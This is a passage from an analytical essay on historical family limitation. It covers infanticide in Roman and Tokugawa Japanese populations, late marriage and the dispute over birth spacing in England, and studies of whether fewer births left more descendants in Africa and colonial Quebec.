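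*Determining the sex of infanticide victims from the late Roman era* describes DNA tests on 43 of the thigh bones. Nineteen gave a result, and 14 of those were from boys. The sewer ran beneath a bathhouse that may also have been a brothel, where women might have kept girls to raise as courtesans. The sample is too small to give this explanation much support, because chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about one time in sixteen if equal numbers of boys and girls had died.

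The British evidence is weaker. Simon Mays, a specialist in ancient skeletons, had noticed that many infants from Roman sites seemed to have died at birth, and took this as a sign of infanticide. Durham University's research page *Professor Rebecca Gowland* summarises the reply that she and Andrew Chamberlain published in 2002. They re-estimated the ages of almost 400 infants and found a spread similar to that expected from natural deaths. The older method estimated age from bones using a formula fitted to babies of known age. Such formulas tend to pull estimates towards the most common ages in that reference group, which can create a false peak. Mays answered in *Comment on ‘A Bayesian approach to ageing perinatal skeletal material’* (2003).

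DNA tests have not shown a preference for killing girls in Britain either. *Sex identification in some putative infanticide victims from Roman Britain* reports nine males and four females among the 13 infants whose sex the researchers could identify. Mays later tested infants from a villa at Hambleden and again found no sign that girls had died more often, according to Live Science's *Ancient Roman Infanticide Didn't Spare Either Sex, DNA Suggests*.

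Graves are poor evidence for exposure. *Infant and child burial rites in Roman Britain* notes that babies who died after abandonment probably did not receive burials that archaeologists could find. It also warns against interpreting graves in Britain by comparison with a site at the other end of the empire, such as Ashkelon. Ashkelon probably does show that some people killed newborns, but it does not show how many did.

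### Childlessness among the Roman elite

Ancient authors often complained that people no longer wanted children. The historian Polybius wrote in the second century BC that the Greeks were avoiding marriage, or rearing only one or two children to leave them rich, and that war or illness then left houses empty. In Petronius's novel the *Satyricon*, nobody in the town of Croton rears children, because a man with heirs receives no dinner invitations while the unmarried and childless reach the highest honours. Petronius was exaggerating wildly for comic effect, but his readers must have known of people who courted the childless rich in the hope of a legacy.

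Between 18 BC and AD 9 the emperor Augustus introduced laws that rewarded parents of several children and penalised the unmarried and childless, partly by restricting what they could inherit. He once separated the married and unmarried knights, the order below the senators, in the forum and showed that most were unmarried. Caldwell notes that the laws seem to have had little success, and that Augustus may have cared more about stable marriages within the upper class than about births.

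Caldwell doubts that fertility fell in the population as a whole. Moralists who thought their age decadent tended to assume that its population was also shrinking, and they had no statistics to check this against. He compares them with demographers in the early twentieth century who believed that African populations were shrinking until censuses proved otherwise. Most Romans' children began working at about ten and supported their parents in old age. Caldwell does accept that the upper classes limited the number of their legitimate children, mainly because they feared dividing the family property.

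Some elite families would have died out even if they had wanted many children. If 55 percent of children die young, each birth has about a 22 percent chance of producing a son who reaches adulthood. A couple with four births has a 36 percent chance of no adult son, and a couple with six births has a 22 percent chance. The disappearance of famous names is therefore weak evidence that families deliberately limited births. Scheidel considered the imperial families the only well-recorded case, and they barely replaced themselves although they apparently did nothing to limit births.

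Fear of dividing an estate could have been adaptive, as Tibetan families' concern for their land may have been. Roman law gave every legitimate child, including daughters, a claim to a share. A senator needed property worth about a million sesterces, so a man with three million could leave that much to each of three children, but not four. Rich women usually gave their babies to wet nurses, which brought the next conception sooner. A rich family that wanted to stay small therefore had to stop having children or expose some of its newborns.

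This would leave more descendants only if the extra wealth produced enough extra grandchildren. If a couple reared two children instead of four, each of the two would need more than twice as many surviving children as each of the four would have had. That is plausible for a peasant whose fields barely feed one family, but hard to believe for a senator's son who inherited half a million sesterces and could still feed as many children as his wife bore. High mortality in the imperial families suggests that great wealth did little to keep children alive. The richer heirs would also have had to use their extra wealth to rear larger families. If they too reared only one or two children, it did not produce more descendants.

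Protecting an inheritance explains complete childlessness even less well, because a childless person has no child to enrich. Leaving everything to a brother's children could serve inclusive fitness, but by Hamilton's rule a man would need two extra nephews or nieces for each child he gave up. Many of the childless rich attracted legacy hunters who were not relatives. Dinner invitations, honours and freedom from the expense of a family explain the choice to remain childless more simply.

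Adoption made that choice easier. A Roman without a son could adopt a grown man to inherit his name, property and family cult. The general Aemilius Paulus gave two of his four sons for adoption by childless noble families. One adopter was the boy's first cousin, but even they shared only an eighth of their genes by recent descent. The wish for an heir normally leads people to have children, but adoption satisfied it with very little gain in fitness.

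A man without legitimate children might still have had descendants, because Roman masters had sex with their slaves. The anthropologist Laura Betzig argued in *Roman Polygyny* (1992) that rich men fathered many children this way. Such children took their mother's status and could not be their father's heirs, so they rarely appear in family records. If Betzig is right, many of the bachelors whom Augustus scolded were still having children. A rich woman could not have unrecorded children with so little risk, so if she chose to stay childless and did not greatly help her relatives have more children, her choice did not serve her genetic fitness. Ancient authors say that such women existed, but nobody can tell how many there were.

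## Family limitation in Tokugawa Japan and in England before 1800

Roman complaints about childlessness came without figures, but historians of Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) and of England after 1540 have records of ordinary families. Japanese village officials listed their villagers almost every year, and English clergy recorded baptisms, marriages and burials. In parts of Japan, couples killed newborns and raised only two or three children. In England, people married late and some never married. Historians disagree about whether married couples there also spaced their births deliberately.

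### Thinning out newborns in Japanese villages

Japanese villagers called the killing of newborns *mabiki*, or thinning out. The history wiki Samurai Archives traces the word to the thinning of rice plants to give the remaining ones more room. Parents apparently thought of their families in a similar way. According to Drixler's *Mabiki* (2013), a history of infanticide in eastern Japan, those who killed newborns saw themselves as responsible parents to the children they chose to keep. They did not consider a newborn fully human, and opponents of infanticide had to persuade them otherwise.

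Historians study the practice mainly through registers that villages kept to certify that nobody was a Christian. The registers list the members of each household and their ages. Babies who died before the next yearly registration, whether from illness or because their parents killed them, were never recorded. The registers therefore undercount both births and infant deaths.

Smith (1977), in *Nakahara*, used such registers, together with tax records, to study one village between 1717 and 1830. The village's name is a pseudonym. Mortality and registered fertility were strikingly low compared with European communities of the same century. Both were low partly because some babies died before they were registered. If 15 percent died naturally before the first registration, for example, true births were about 18 percent higher than registered ones. But Smith concluded that infanticide was the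 main reason for the low registered fertility.

His best evidence was the sex of successive children. Families with more boys than girls tended to register a girl next, and families with more girls tended to register a boy. Parents could produce this pattern by killing some newborns of the sex they already had more of. If families with too many boys killed half of their newborn boys, only a third of the next children they registered would be boys. Stopping or spacing births could not produce the pattern, because the next baby is about equally likely to be a boy or a girl whatever the sex of its siblings.

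This kind of infanticide is hard to detect in a census. Some families kill boys and others kill girls, so a village can have a normal sex ratio even if parents kill many babies. The Netsilik figures were easier to interpret because Netsilik parents killed only girls.

Birth order gives weaker evidence. *Toward an Analysis of Demographic and Economic Change in Tokugawa Japan* examines Fujito, a village in Okayama, between 1775 and 1863. On average, women there had just over three children, the first at 24.6 and the last between 35 and 37. Last-born children were boys more often than chance would explain. The study infers abortion and infanticide from the early last births and the surplus of last-born boys. But if every couple stopped having children after its first son, every last-born child would be a boy, even if half of all babies were girls and none were killed.

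The gaps between births in Fujito are harder to explain without some form of control. A woman with three evenly spaced children, the first at age 24.6 and the last at 36, had them almost six years apart. Even !Kung women, who nursed for years and walked long distances, had births about four years apart.

### How many newborns did parents kill?

Drixler's *Conjuring the Ghosts of Missing Children* (2015) estimates how many babies are missing from registers in eastern Japan that covered 4.9 million person-years between 1660 and 1872. He simulated how many conceptions and births the same population would have had without abortion or infanticide, using input values from eastern Japan where possible and from similar populations otherwise. He concluded that in several decades of the eighteenth century, at least 40 percent of pregnancies must have ended in abortion or infanticide.

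Simple arithmetic shows why small families required such a high rate, implausible as it may seem. Suppose a couple has 15 fertile years together, and the next birth comes 36 months after a baby they keep or 12 months after one they kill.

| Babies kept | Babies killed | Total births | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 82% |

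In this example, a couple would have to kill three babies to raise one fewer child. Few women are likely to have borne eleven children and kept two. Couples with very small families probably also abstained from sex, aborted pregnancies or lost a spouse while still fertile.

The estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions. If women in eastern Japan nursed longer than Drixler assumed, or spent more time apart from husbands who worked elsewhere, fewer pregnancies are missing than he estimated. The estimate also combines abortion with infanticide, because the two look the same in a register. Smith's evidence from the sex of children supports the same conclusion without relying on these assumptions.

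### Campaigns against infanticide and the return of large families

Rulers had reasons to object to family limitation, since it left fewer people to work the land and pay taxes. *Mabiki* recounts that, as villages shrank in the eighteenth century, posters appeared showing women who killed their babies as she-devils. Governments also offered to pay their subjects to have more children.

In eastern Japan, population growth resumed in the nineteenth century, and more and more parents raised all their children. By 1925 women there were having nearly six children each, where people had once thought it extravagant to raise four. The change was slow and incomplete, and modern Japanese statistics still contain traces of hundreds of thousands of infanticides.

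The campaigns may have changed both what parents thought of newborns and what they could afford. But their effect is hard to separate from the effects of better harvests, new sources of income and changing ideas that spread without official help. Comparing neighbouring villages under different rulers would be more informative if one ruler introduced payments years before the other and family sizes had been similar before then.

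Whatever caused the recovery, couples in the same region were raising far more children within a few generations, so the small families of the eighteenth century did not reflect a fixed biological limit.

### One heir and scarce land

If Lack's argument about birds applies to Japanese parents, small families might have left them with more descendants, because land was scarce and a farm could support only so many people. Smith thought that villagers understood how a family's size and makeup affected its farming, and that they planned their families accordingly. They killed newborns mainly as a form of planning, rather than because of poverty or a sudden crisis.

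A small family might farm more efficiently, eat better, owe less and keep its land, but as with the Roman senators' estates, this leaves more descendants only if the heirs raise larger families.

Japanese inheritance practice further weakens the adaptive reading. A farm usually went to one heir, while the other children married out, were adopted into another household or left to find work. Another son therefore did not halve his brother's land, as he might have in Tibet. He consumed food and took up his mother's time for some years, and then had some chance of having a family of his own.

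An invented example shows that the larger family can have more grandchildren even if that chance is small. Suppose 70 percent of the children whom parents keep reach adulthood, so that three children yield 2.1 adults on average and five yield 3.5. The first two adults each have two surviving children. Any others average one each, because half never marry. The smaller family then has 4.1 grandchildren and the larger one 5.5. The smaller family would do as well only if the two additional children reduced the number of surviving children that each of the first two had by about a third. That might happen on a very poor farm, but it seems unlikely on a comfortable one.

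In some villages, couples raised too few children to replace themselves. A couple that raised two children replaced itself only if both survived to have families, and a couple that raised three needed two of them to do so. As a village shrank, each remaining family should also have had more land, so fear of leaving children landless became a weaker reason to kill newborns.

Births alone do not show which villages failed to replace their populations. Fujito grew from 596 people to 694 in 88 years, or about 0.17 percent a year, although its women had only slightly more than three children each, so low mortality or newcomers must explain the growth. Villages can also shrink because people move to towns or die in famines. The study of Fujito rejected famine as the cause of its slow growth, but the north-east suffered much worse famines than Okayama.

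Some *mabiki* probably served fitness by protecting older children, especially after closely spaced births or in bad years. The regular killing of healthy babies by families who could have fed them is much harder to explain this way. Such killings seem to have been rare in Daly and Wilson's survey of 60 societies but were apparently common in eighteenth-century Japan. If parents wanted a prosperous household that would outlast them, this wish would once have led to more descendants, but here it probably led to fewer.

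### The dispute over Qing China

Historians of China disagree about whether low marital fertility was deliberate. Lee and Wang, in *One Quarter of Humanity* (1999), argued that Chinese couples kept births within marriage far below European levels, and that infanticide and abortion were also widespread. They and their colleagues thought couples started having children late, stopped early and left long gaps between births. Wolf (2001), in *Is There Evidence of Birth Control in Late Imperial China?*, objected that most couples wanted to raise as many sons as they could, though not as many children as possible. Wolf and Engelen (2011), in *Fertility and Fertility Control in Prerevolutionary China*, found no evidence of widespread deliberate control and put China's total fertility well above Europe's. Both sides could be right about the level of births, because Chinese wives may have had fewer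 children per year of marriage but more in total if nearly all women married young. A later study of the Qing imperial family, *Fertility control in historical China revisited* (2012), points out that couples with more children seem more likely to have another until researchers allow for differences between couples. The same problem is central to the dispute about England.

### Late marriage and lifelong singleness in western Europe

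In *European Marriage Patterns in Perspective* (1965), the demographer John Hajnal divided Europe along a line from St Petersburg to Trieste. West of it, women typically married in their mid-twenties, and often more than one in ten never married. East of it, as in most of the world, nearly all women married, and they married younger. Western couples usually set up their own households, so many young people first spent years working as servants and saving.

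*Malthus in the Bedroom* (Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf, 2017) analysed families from 26 English parishes between 1540 and 1850. Wives married at 24.5 on average and gave birth about every two and a half years.

A rough calculation shows how much the pattern reduced births. A woman who married at 18 and had a child every 2.5 years until 40 would have about nine children. If she married at 24.5, she would have about six. If 15 percent of women also stayed single and childless, the average for all women would fall to a little over five. Late marriage accounts for most of the total reduction.

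The economist Thomas Malthus called restraint of this kind a preventive check, because it slowed population growth by preventing births rather than by killing people, as famine and disease did. If couples waited until they could afford to marry, they should have married sooner when wages were high. Cinnirella and colleagues found that unmarried women were about 23 percent more likely to marry at any given time when wages were one standard deviation higher, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

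Marrying earlier would not have left every woman with more descendants. A servant with no savings who married at 18 might have had a baby she could not feed. But many who waited were healthy young women who would have gained several fertile years by marrying earlier. By the figures above, a woman who married at 18 would have had nearly 50 percent more births than one who married at 24.5. She would have had fewer surviving children only if her children's survival rate was less than 70 percent of the rate for the later-marrying woman's children.

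For those who never married, as for Tibetan monks and younger brothers on Tikopia, the question is whether helping relatives made up for the children they did not have. Some servants may have sent money home or helped to raise nieces and nephews, but nobody has shown that this help was enough.

### Did English couples space their births?

*Malthus in the Bedroom* used records of 62,223 births in 15,845 families to challenge historians' long-held view that married couples in England did nothing to limit births.

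When real wages were one standard deviation higher, a mother's chance of conceiving again in any given month was about 10 percent higher. Couples therefore waited longer between births when wages were low, by an estimated 54 days for a fall of one and a half standard deviations. If wages stayed low throughout a 15-year marriage, the couple would have only about a third of a birth fewer. Wages had no clear effect on when women had their last child.

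The second claim is that couples with more surviving children waited longer before having another. This is called parity-dependent control, where parity is the number of children a woman has already borne. It would be stronger evidence of planning, because hunger may lower a woman's fertility biologically, but there is no obvious biological way for the number of her living children to do so.

Deliberate birth spacing is hard to detect because couples differ in fecundity, their biological capacity to have children. Suppose half of all couples have births two years apart and the other half four years apart. The average interval after the first child is then three years. Only the faster couples have a fifth child within ten years of their first. If they then deliberately lengthen their intervals to two and a half years, the average after the fifth child is still shorter than the average after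 the first, so comparing the two hides the change in their behavior.

Cinnirella and colleagues therefore compared each couple only with itself. They found that a mother with six or more surviving children was only 6 percent as likely to conceive in a given month as she had been with one. Before this adjustment, couples with several surviving children had appeared almost as likely to conceive as those with one.

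### Impossible mothers and simulated families

Clark and Cummins (2019), in *Randomness in the Bedroom*, argued that the statistical method had created this result. Mothers with six surviving children still had a baby every two or three years. If having that many children had cut their chance of conceiving by 94 percent, they would have had a baby every month or two when they had only one child. The model avoided this impossible birth rate by making fecundity rise with age, so that a woman was seven times as fecund at 40 as in her early twenties, which is also biologically impossible.

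They then built a simulated population in which no one controlled births. Each woman's chance of giving birth depended only on her age and her own level of fecundity. When they compared each simulated mother with herself, as the 2017 study had done with real mothers, they found what looked like even stronger control.

Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2019), in *Further Evidence of Within-Marriage Fertility Control in Pre-Transitional England*, replied that the criticism rested on a trivial simulation, not a formal account of the bias. But they tried other ways of allowing for fecundity. In one, they grouped couples by the time between marriage and first birth, since more fecund couples usually conceive sooner. In another, they assumed that each couple had an unobserved level of fecundity and estimated how much these levels varied.

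The table compares the results. Each number is the chance of conceiving again in a given month relative to that of a mother with one surviving child, so 0.50 would mean half the chance.

| Surviving children | 2017, no adjustment for fecundity | 2017, each couple compared with itself | Simulated couples with no control, same method | 2019, grouped by time to first birth | 2019, hidden fecundity estimated |
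|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 6 (or more, in the first three columns) | 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The new estimates are much smaller and much more believable. With six surviving children, the reduction is 13 or 37 percent instead of 94. Cinnirella and colleagues accept that the estimated size of birth control's effect within marriage depends on the method, but they call its existence incontestable, which is too confident. The time to a first birth depends partly on luck, so it measures fecundity poorly, and the hidden-fecundity model produces a different result from the same records.

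### Tests that avoid comparing each mother with herself

Age at marriage provides another test for fertility control. Women who married at 15 to 19 had 2.95 surviving children at age 30, compared with 1.41 for those who married at 25 to 29. If couples limited births as their families grew, the women who married young should have had fewer births in their early thirties than those who married later. Clark and Cummins found that they did not. Births also fell at the same rate in both groups as the women grew older.

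This counts heavily against the strong control that the 2017 study reported, but less against the weaker control in the reply. If women who married young were 10 or 20 percent more fecund, this could have hidden a reduction of about that size.

Twins provide a better test because no couple plans them. Clark, Cummins and Curtis (2020), in *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations*, studied 709,262 births in England, France and Quebec, including those of 16,580 twins. If couples had no target number of children, a twin birth should add one to their total births. If all English couples had aimed for a certain number of surviving children, it should have added only about 0.43, because most would have had fewer later births. Families with twins had about one more birth than similar families without them.

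The twins test cannot detect couples who delayed births only in hard times. Henderson (2026), in *Endogenous fertility in pre-transition England*, adds that women who have non-identical twins tend to be more fecund. Their extra births could offset some deliberate restraint.

Henderson studied a lottery that a London charity held from 1758 to 1872 for poor but respectable young women who had attended its school. Up to six at a time drew tickets, and the winner received £100 if she married within six months. In the 1780s, former pupils typically earned £3 a year as servants, so the prize was worth more than thirty years' wages. Winners married earlier but did not have more children, because they had longer intervals between births. Since chance decided who won, differences in fecundity should not explain the result. Henderson concludes that couples used birth spacing as a substitute for late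 marriage.

This is good evidence for deliberate spacing, but it comes from a small and unusual group, with only about 228 lotteries in more than a century. The money may also have changed whom the winners married. The parish was near the London docks, and a woman in a hurry to marry might have chosen a sailor who was often away. Greater wealth is a less likely explanation, since richer English couples generally had shorter intervals between births.

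People at the time knew of withdrawal, and wives could reduce how often they had sex by working late or sharing a bed with their children. But knowledge of contraception was uneven. Francis Place, who published one of England's first pamphlets in favour of it, had 15 children and claimed that the idea had not occurred to him before 1818.

### Hunger or choice

The link between wages and birth intervals has held up better in the dispute than the effect of family size, but its cause remains uncertain. Clark and Cummins suggest that mothers who ate less in bad years may simply have conceived more slowly, as Hadza women did in years without rain. *Malthus in the Bedroom* still found the link after adjusting for temperature and national death rates, but neither closely measures what a particular mother ate.

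The main evidence for a deliberate choice was that wages mattered more to couples with more children. But this result came from comparing each couple with itself, which is the method in dispute. A mother with several children might also have given them part of her own food when it was scarce.

Delaying a birth by two months in a bad year barely reduces the number of a couple's descendants, and it may protect a child who is still nursing. Even if every English couple did this on purpose, it would be weak evidence that couples acted against their genetic fitness. Late marriage prevented far more births than these delays did.

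### Japan and England as tests for divergence

Japan comes closer than England to a clear case of family limitation that did not serve genetic fitness. For generations, couples in some eastern villages raised too few children to replace themselves, although many could apparently have fed more. In England, married couples had a birth every two and a half years and generally had large families. Departures from fitness there are most likely among people who married late or not at all, though some of them lacked the money to marry sooner.

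Neither the Japanese nor the English records contain the comparison needed to tell whether family limitation served genetic fitness. In Japan, researchers would need to compare families in the same village with similar amounts of land, some of whom kept three babies and others five, and count their surviving grandchildren. As with the Netsilik, a shrinking population is not enough to answer the question. The registers also track households better than individuals. A younger son who left for a town, or a daughter who married into another village, may disappear from them along with any children. This makes large families look less successful than they were, because they had more children to send away.

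English parish records have a similar weakness. The 2017 study began with about 80,000 families but could use only a fifth of them, partly because many wives' ages were unknown. When a couple moved to another parish, their later births are also missing from the first parish's records. Studies of birth intervals cover only couples, so they cannot show what became of people who never married or whether those people helped their relatives raise more children. To count grandchildren, historians need records that follow people when they move, such as the genealogies of early Quebec.

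## Whether fewer births left more descendants among farmers and herders

Historians can seldom count a couple's grandchildren from Japanese and English records. Elsewhere, researchers have compared people who had many births with people who had few, counting at least their surviving children. Several of these studies are of African farmers and herders who used little or no contraception. Some also examine how siblings affected one another's marriages. Two economists have traced families in colonial Quebec over several generations.

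### The Dogon of Mali

The Dogon live in cliffside villages in Mali and grow millet. Strassmann (2011), in *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People*, reports that they have no demand for contraceptives and that women most often have ten births.

In 2002 Strassmann and Gillespie reported that Dogon women with about 10.5 births had the most children who survived to age ten, an average of 4.1 (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 4.8). Women with more births had fewer surviving children. However, women with ten or eleven births did not have significantly more surviving children than women with six.

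This does not show that six births left as many surviving children as ten. For six births to produce 4.1 survivors, 68 percent of the children would have to live, compared with 39 percent at 10.5 births. Women with six births may well have had half a surviving child fewer than the maximum, a difference that a small study could easily miss. If six births really did leave about as many survivors as ten, a woman who stopped at six lost few descendants and avoided four or five pregnancies, any of which might have killed her. But Dogon women usually went on to about ten births, close to the estimated best number, so most of them were not stopping early.

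The study found a downturn partly because Dogon children competed strongly for food and care. Strassmann had earlier followed 176 children for eight years and found that each additional child under about ten in the extended family raised a child's odds of dying by 26 percent. In a later study of 1,700 children, those whose mothers had more children grew more slowly. Relatives did little to help, and children survived no better in extended families than in nuclear ones. Children were nearly twice as likely to die if their father's mother was alive, perhaps because frail old women ate more than they produced.

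Children are less of a burden in some other farming populations. Strassmann cites research on Maya farmers in Mexico, where girls had produced 94 percent as much as they had consumed by the time they married, and boys 80 percent. Another birth in such a family takes less from the older children, so the Dogon curve may not apply there.

### Co-wives in northern Ghana

For *Quality-quantity tradeoff of human offspring under adverse environmental conditions*, Meij, van Bodegom and colleagues (2009) interviewed 2,461 women in a very poor farming district of northern Ghana, compared with only 167 in the Dogon study. The table shows some of the Ghana figures. The last column is the number of births multiplied by the share of children still alive.

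| Births | Women | Children still alive | Living children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 92% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 220 | 86% | 3.4 |
| 6 | 362 | 81% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 253 | 69% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 165 | 59% | 5.9 |
| 12 | 22 | 51% | 6.1 |

These figures exaggerate the harm of large families, because women with more births were older and their children had had more years in which to die. After Meij and colleagues adjusted for the mother's age, her tribe and the household's wealth, each additional birth lowered the share of surviving children by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4 points before adjustment.

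With a reduction of this size, another birth slightly raises each child's risk of dying but still leaves the mother with more surviving children. In the table's source data, 74 percent of the children of women with seven births were alive, or about 5.2 children per woman. If an eighth birth lowered that share by 2.3 points, the woman would have about 5.7 living children.

Because many men in the district had several wives, Meij and colleagues could make a better comparison, between 388 pairs of co-wives of similar age whose children ate communal meals and slept in the same hut. A smaller share of children survived for the wife with more births. In a related analysis comparing all the women within each household, that share fell by 2.8 percentage points with each additional birth, so differences in household wealth do not seem to have hidden much of the harm.

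Some of this reduction may be reverse causation, since a mother who loses a nursing baby conceives again sooner. Meij and colleagues thought this effect was small because only 40 percent of deaths under fifteen happened before age two, around when children stopped nursing. But 40 percent is a large share, and correcting for the effect would make additional births look even less harmful.

After adjustment, the number of living children levelled off at about seven, although a curve that fell again among the largest families fitted the data equally well. Levelling off makes more sense for humans, because a woman bears her children over many years. A tenth baby competes with the eighth and ninth, but may not compete with the first, who may already be grown up. Lack's model of clutch size fits a woman's lifetime births poorly because chicks in a nest all need food at once.

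Meij and colleagues suggest that women might do best to stop having children when the gains become small, since each pregnancy puts the mother and her young children at risk. This is plausible, but they interviewed only living women and so could not measure how many mothers had died.

### How many births would have been best in the African surveys

Lawson and colleagues' analysis of much larger African surveys supports the same conclusion. In Mali, where the Dogon live, their model predicted that the poorest mothers would have the most surviving children at about 19 births, and the best-off mothers at about 14.

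Neither number is realistic. Fewer than 5 percent of the women surveyed had more than ten births, so the researchers had to extend the curve far beyond their data. To have 19 births in 25 years, a woman would need to give birth about every 17 months, and the same surveys show that children born so close together die more often. The best number must therefore be lower than the model predicts. The evidence is much firmer up to about ten births, where additional births increased the number of surviving children.

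Much of the harm appears to come from close spacing. Each additional birth lowered children's odds of survival by 28 percent if the mother was under 25, but by only 10 percent if she was 40 or older. A woman who has had five births by 24 must have had them close together, while an older woman could have spread them out.

Lawson and colleagues also checked for reverse causation, since parents might have had more children to replace one who died. When they adjusted for the number of younger siblings, the estimated harm fell from 14 to 10 percent per birth, so replacement births can explain only part of it.

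The Dogon results differ from the survey results either because the Dogon are unusual or because Strassmann had better data. Lawson and colleagues note that the Dogon combined high child mortality with unusually strong competition between children. They also acknowledge that Strassmann's study adjusted for more differences between families and followed children as they grew up, while the surveys relied on mothers' memories. A mother of ten who forgot two babies who died would be recorded as a mother of eight with fewer losses, so the surveys would miss some of the deaths in large families.

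### Brothers who share herds or land

A surviving son adds to his parents' long-run fitness only if he has children. Among herders and farmers, he may first need livestock or land from his parents, and his brothers may want the same animals and fields.

Ruth Mace found competition between brothers among the Gabbra, nomadic herders in northern Kenya, and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found it among the Kipsigis, who farm and keep livestock in the south-west. In both groups, men with more elder brothers married later and had fewer surviving children, according to *Are elder siblings helpers or competitors?* (2013). Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that daughters, who did not inherit, did as well or better when they had more sisters.

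Competition between brothers does not by itself make fewer sons better for the parents. Suppose *n* sons divide a herd equally, and a son who had the whole herd would have *c* surviving children. Then

grandchildren through sons = n × c × (1 ÷ n)^k

Here *k* measures how strongly a man's number of children depends on his share of the herd. If *k* is 0.5, each of four brothers has 29 percent fewer children than each of two brothers would, but the four together give their parents 41 percent more grandchildren. The parents would have more grandchildren by having fewer sons only if *k* were above 1, so that halving a man's share cut his number of children by more than half.

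Fewer births could leave more descendants when a family has barely enough wealth for one son to marry. A son who inherits half of the required marriage payment may never find a wife. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite mathematical models in which smaller families are best because raising children and marrying them off is expensive. But parents could avoid the problem without having fewer children by giving one son enough to marry and leaving another with little.

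### Land reform in Ethiopia

Comparing men with many and few brothers can mislead if large families differ from small ones in other ways. A land reform in Ethiopia allowed Mhairi Gibson and Eshetu Gurmu to test whether inheritance itself caused the competition. After the Marxist revolution of the 1970s, the government confiscated farmland and redistributed it periodically until the early 1990s. Families received land according to their size, so an extra brother did not reduce the amount of land the state provided per son (*Inequality in the household and rural–urban migration in Ethiopian farmers*).

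Gibson and Gurmu reported in 2011 that siblings had little effect on reproductive success in families that took part in the government's land redistribution. Where sons inherited land instead, men with more elder brothers had smaller farms and fewer surviving children. *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* adds that brothers cooperated more where the government distributed the land.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between herders and foragers, since both groups of men were farmers in the same country. But the reform was not a randomised trial. The men who inherited may have been younger on average or come of age when land was scarcer, and either could have affected their chances of marrying. The study also shows only how brothers affected one another, not whether parents with fewer sons had more grandchildren.

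Evidence from historical Finland also supports the role of inherited land. *Are elder siblings helpers or competitors?* finds that Finnish men with more elder brothers and women with more elder sisters had lower reproductive success. The eldest son inherited most of the family's property. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* (2026) reports that having siblings tended to delay marriage mainly in landowning families. Brothers had only a weak effect among the landless. But in landowning families, women with many younger sisters had more children once they married.

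### Favouring some children instead of having fewer

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, who reviewed these studies in 2016, accept that very short intervals between births increase infant deaths. But apart from the Dogon study, they found no case in which women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births. Even among the !Kung and the Ache, women with more births had more surviving children.

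The review also cited research showing that, in populations without contraception, having more siblings reduced adults' reproductive success only where families passed on material wealth. Foragers usually have little to inherit, and siblings may share food, look after one another's children or support each other in disputes.

Where inheritance did create competition, parents typically had many children and treated them unequally. Some left everything to the eldest or youngest son. Others delayed or prevented the marriages of certain children, as Tibetan parents did with sons who became monks. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder call this an "heirs and spares" strategy. It makes sense when parents cannot know which children will live. If 40 percent of boys die before adulthood, a couple with two sons has a 16 percent chance of no adult heir, but a couple with four has less than a 3 percent chance.

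In their review, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found little evidence that people before modern birth control increased their fitness by having fewer children and investing more in each. How often a woman gave birth probably depended more on her energy reserves. They think modern parents' choice to limit their families to help their children succeed may be a radical shift in behaviour, not simply an extension of older strategies.

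Tokugawa Japan doesn't fit that last claim well, because villagers there often left their property to a single heir but still killed newborns to keep their families small.

Most of the studies in the review may also make large families look safer than they are, because healthier women can have more children and lose fewer of them. Adjusting for wealth and comparing co-wives reduce this bias but cannot remove all differences in health between women. The African results are consistent enough that small families are unlikely to have a large hidden advantage, but having one or two fewer births could still bring a modest benefit.

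### Moderate fecundity in colonial Quebec

The best evidence that a moderate number of births could leave more descendants comes from the Catholic parish registers of Quebec. *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity* (Galor and Klemp, 2019) used genealogies of nearly half a million people who lived between 1608 and 1800. It found that the most fecund couples had the most children, but couples of moderate fecundity had the most descendants after several generations.

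No register records a couple's fecundity, so Galor and Klemp used the time between marriage and first birth as a proxy, as Cinnirella and colleagues did for England. A shorter delay indicates higher fecundity only if couples begin having regular sex when they marry and do not use birth control. The delay is a better measure of fecundity than the number of children a woman has, which depends on how long both she and her husband live. Galor and Klemp knew the delay for 53,154 mothers, all of whom gave birth within 142 weeks of marrying.

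Couples who conceived soon after the wedding had more surviving children, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Those with moderate fecundity has been given an evolutionary upper hand*. But when Galor and Klemp followed the descendants of early settlers for four more generations in *Be Fruitful and Multiply?*, an earlier version of the study, couples who had taken a few months longer to conceive had more descendants. In *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, Galor and Klemp (2014) attribute this to a negative effect of high fecundity on each child's survival, education and age at marriage.

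A delay of a few months can hardly explain the result by itself. If a woman has a baby every two and a half years, starting four months later means about 0.13 fewer births. A noticeable difference in the number of descendants must come from something else that the delay reflects, such as how quickly she conceived throughout the marriage or how her family differed from others.

### What the delay to a first birth measures

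As in the English study, luck makes the delay a noisy measure of fecundity. If every couple had a 20 percent chance of conceiving each month, one in five would conceive in the first month, while about one in four would still be waiting after six. Some couples would look much more fecund than others in the registers, even though all were equally fecund.

Noise of this kind would normally make the relationship between fecundity and descendants look weaker than it is. However, a later version of *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* relies on the random part of the delay. Galor and Klemp had good reason to use it, since luck does not depend on a family's wealth or health. But couples who are only lucky in the first month conceive no faster afterwards. If the remaining differences in delay are pure luck, they show the effect of an early first birth, not of lifelong fecundity. If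 they also reflect lasting differences in fecundity, health and family background may still affect the result.

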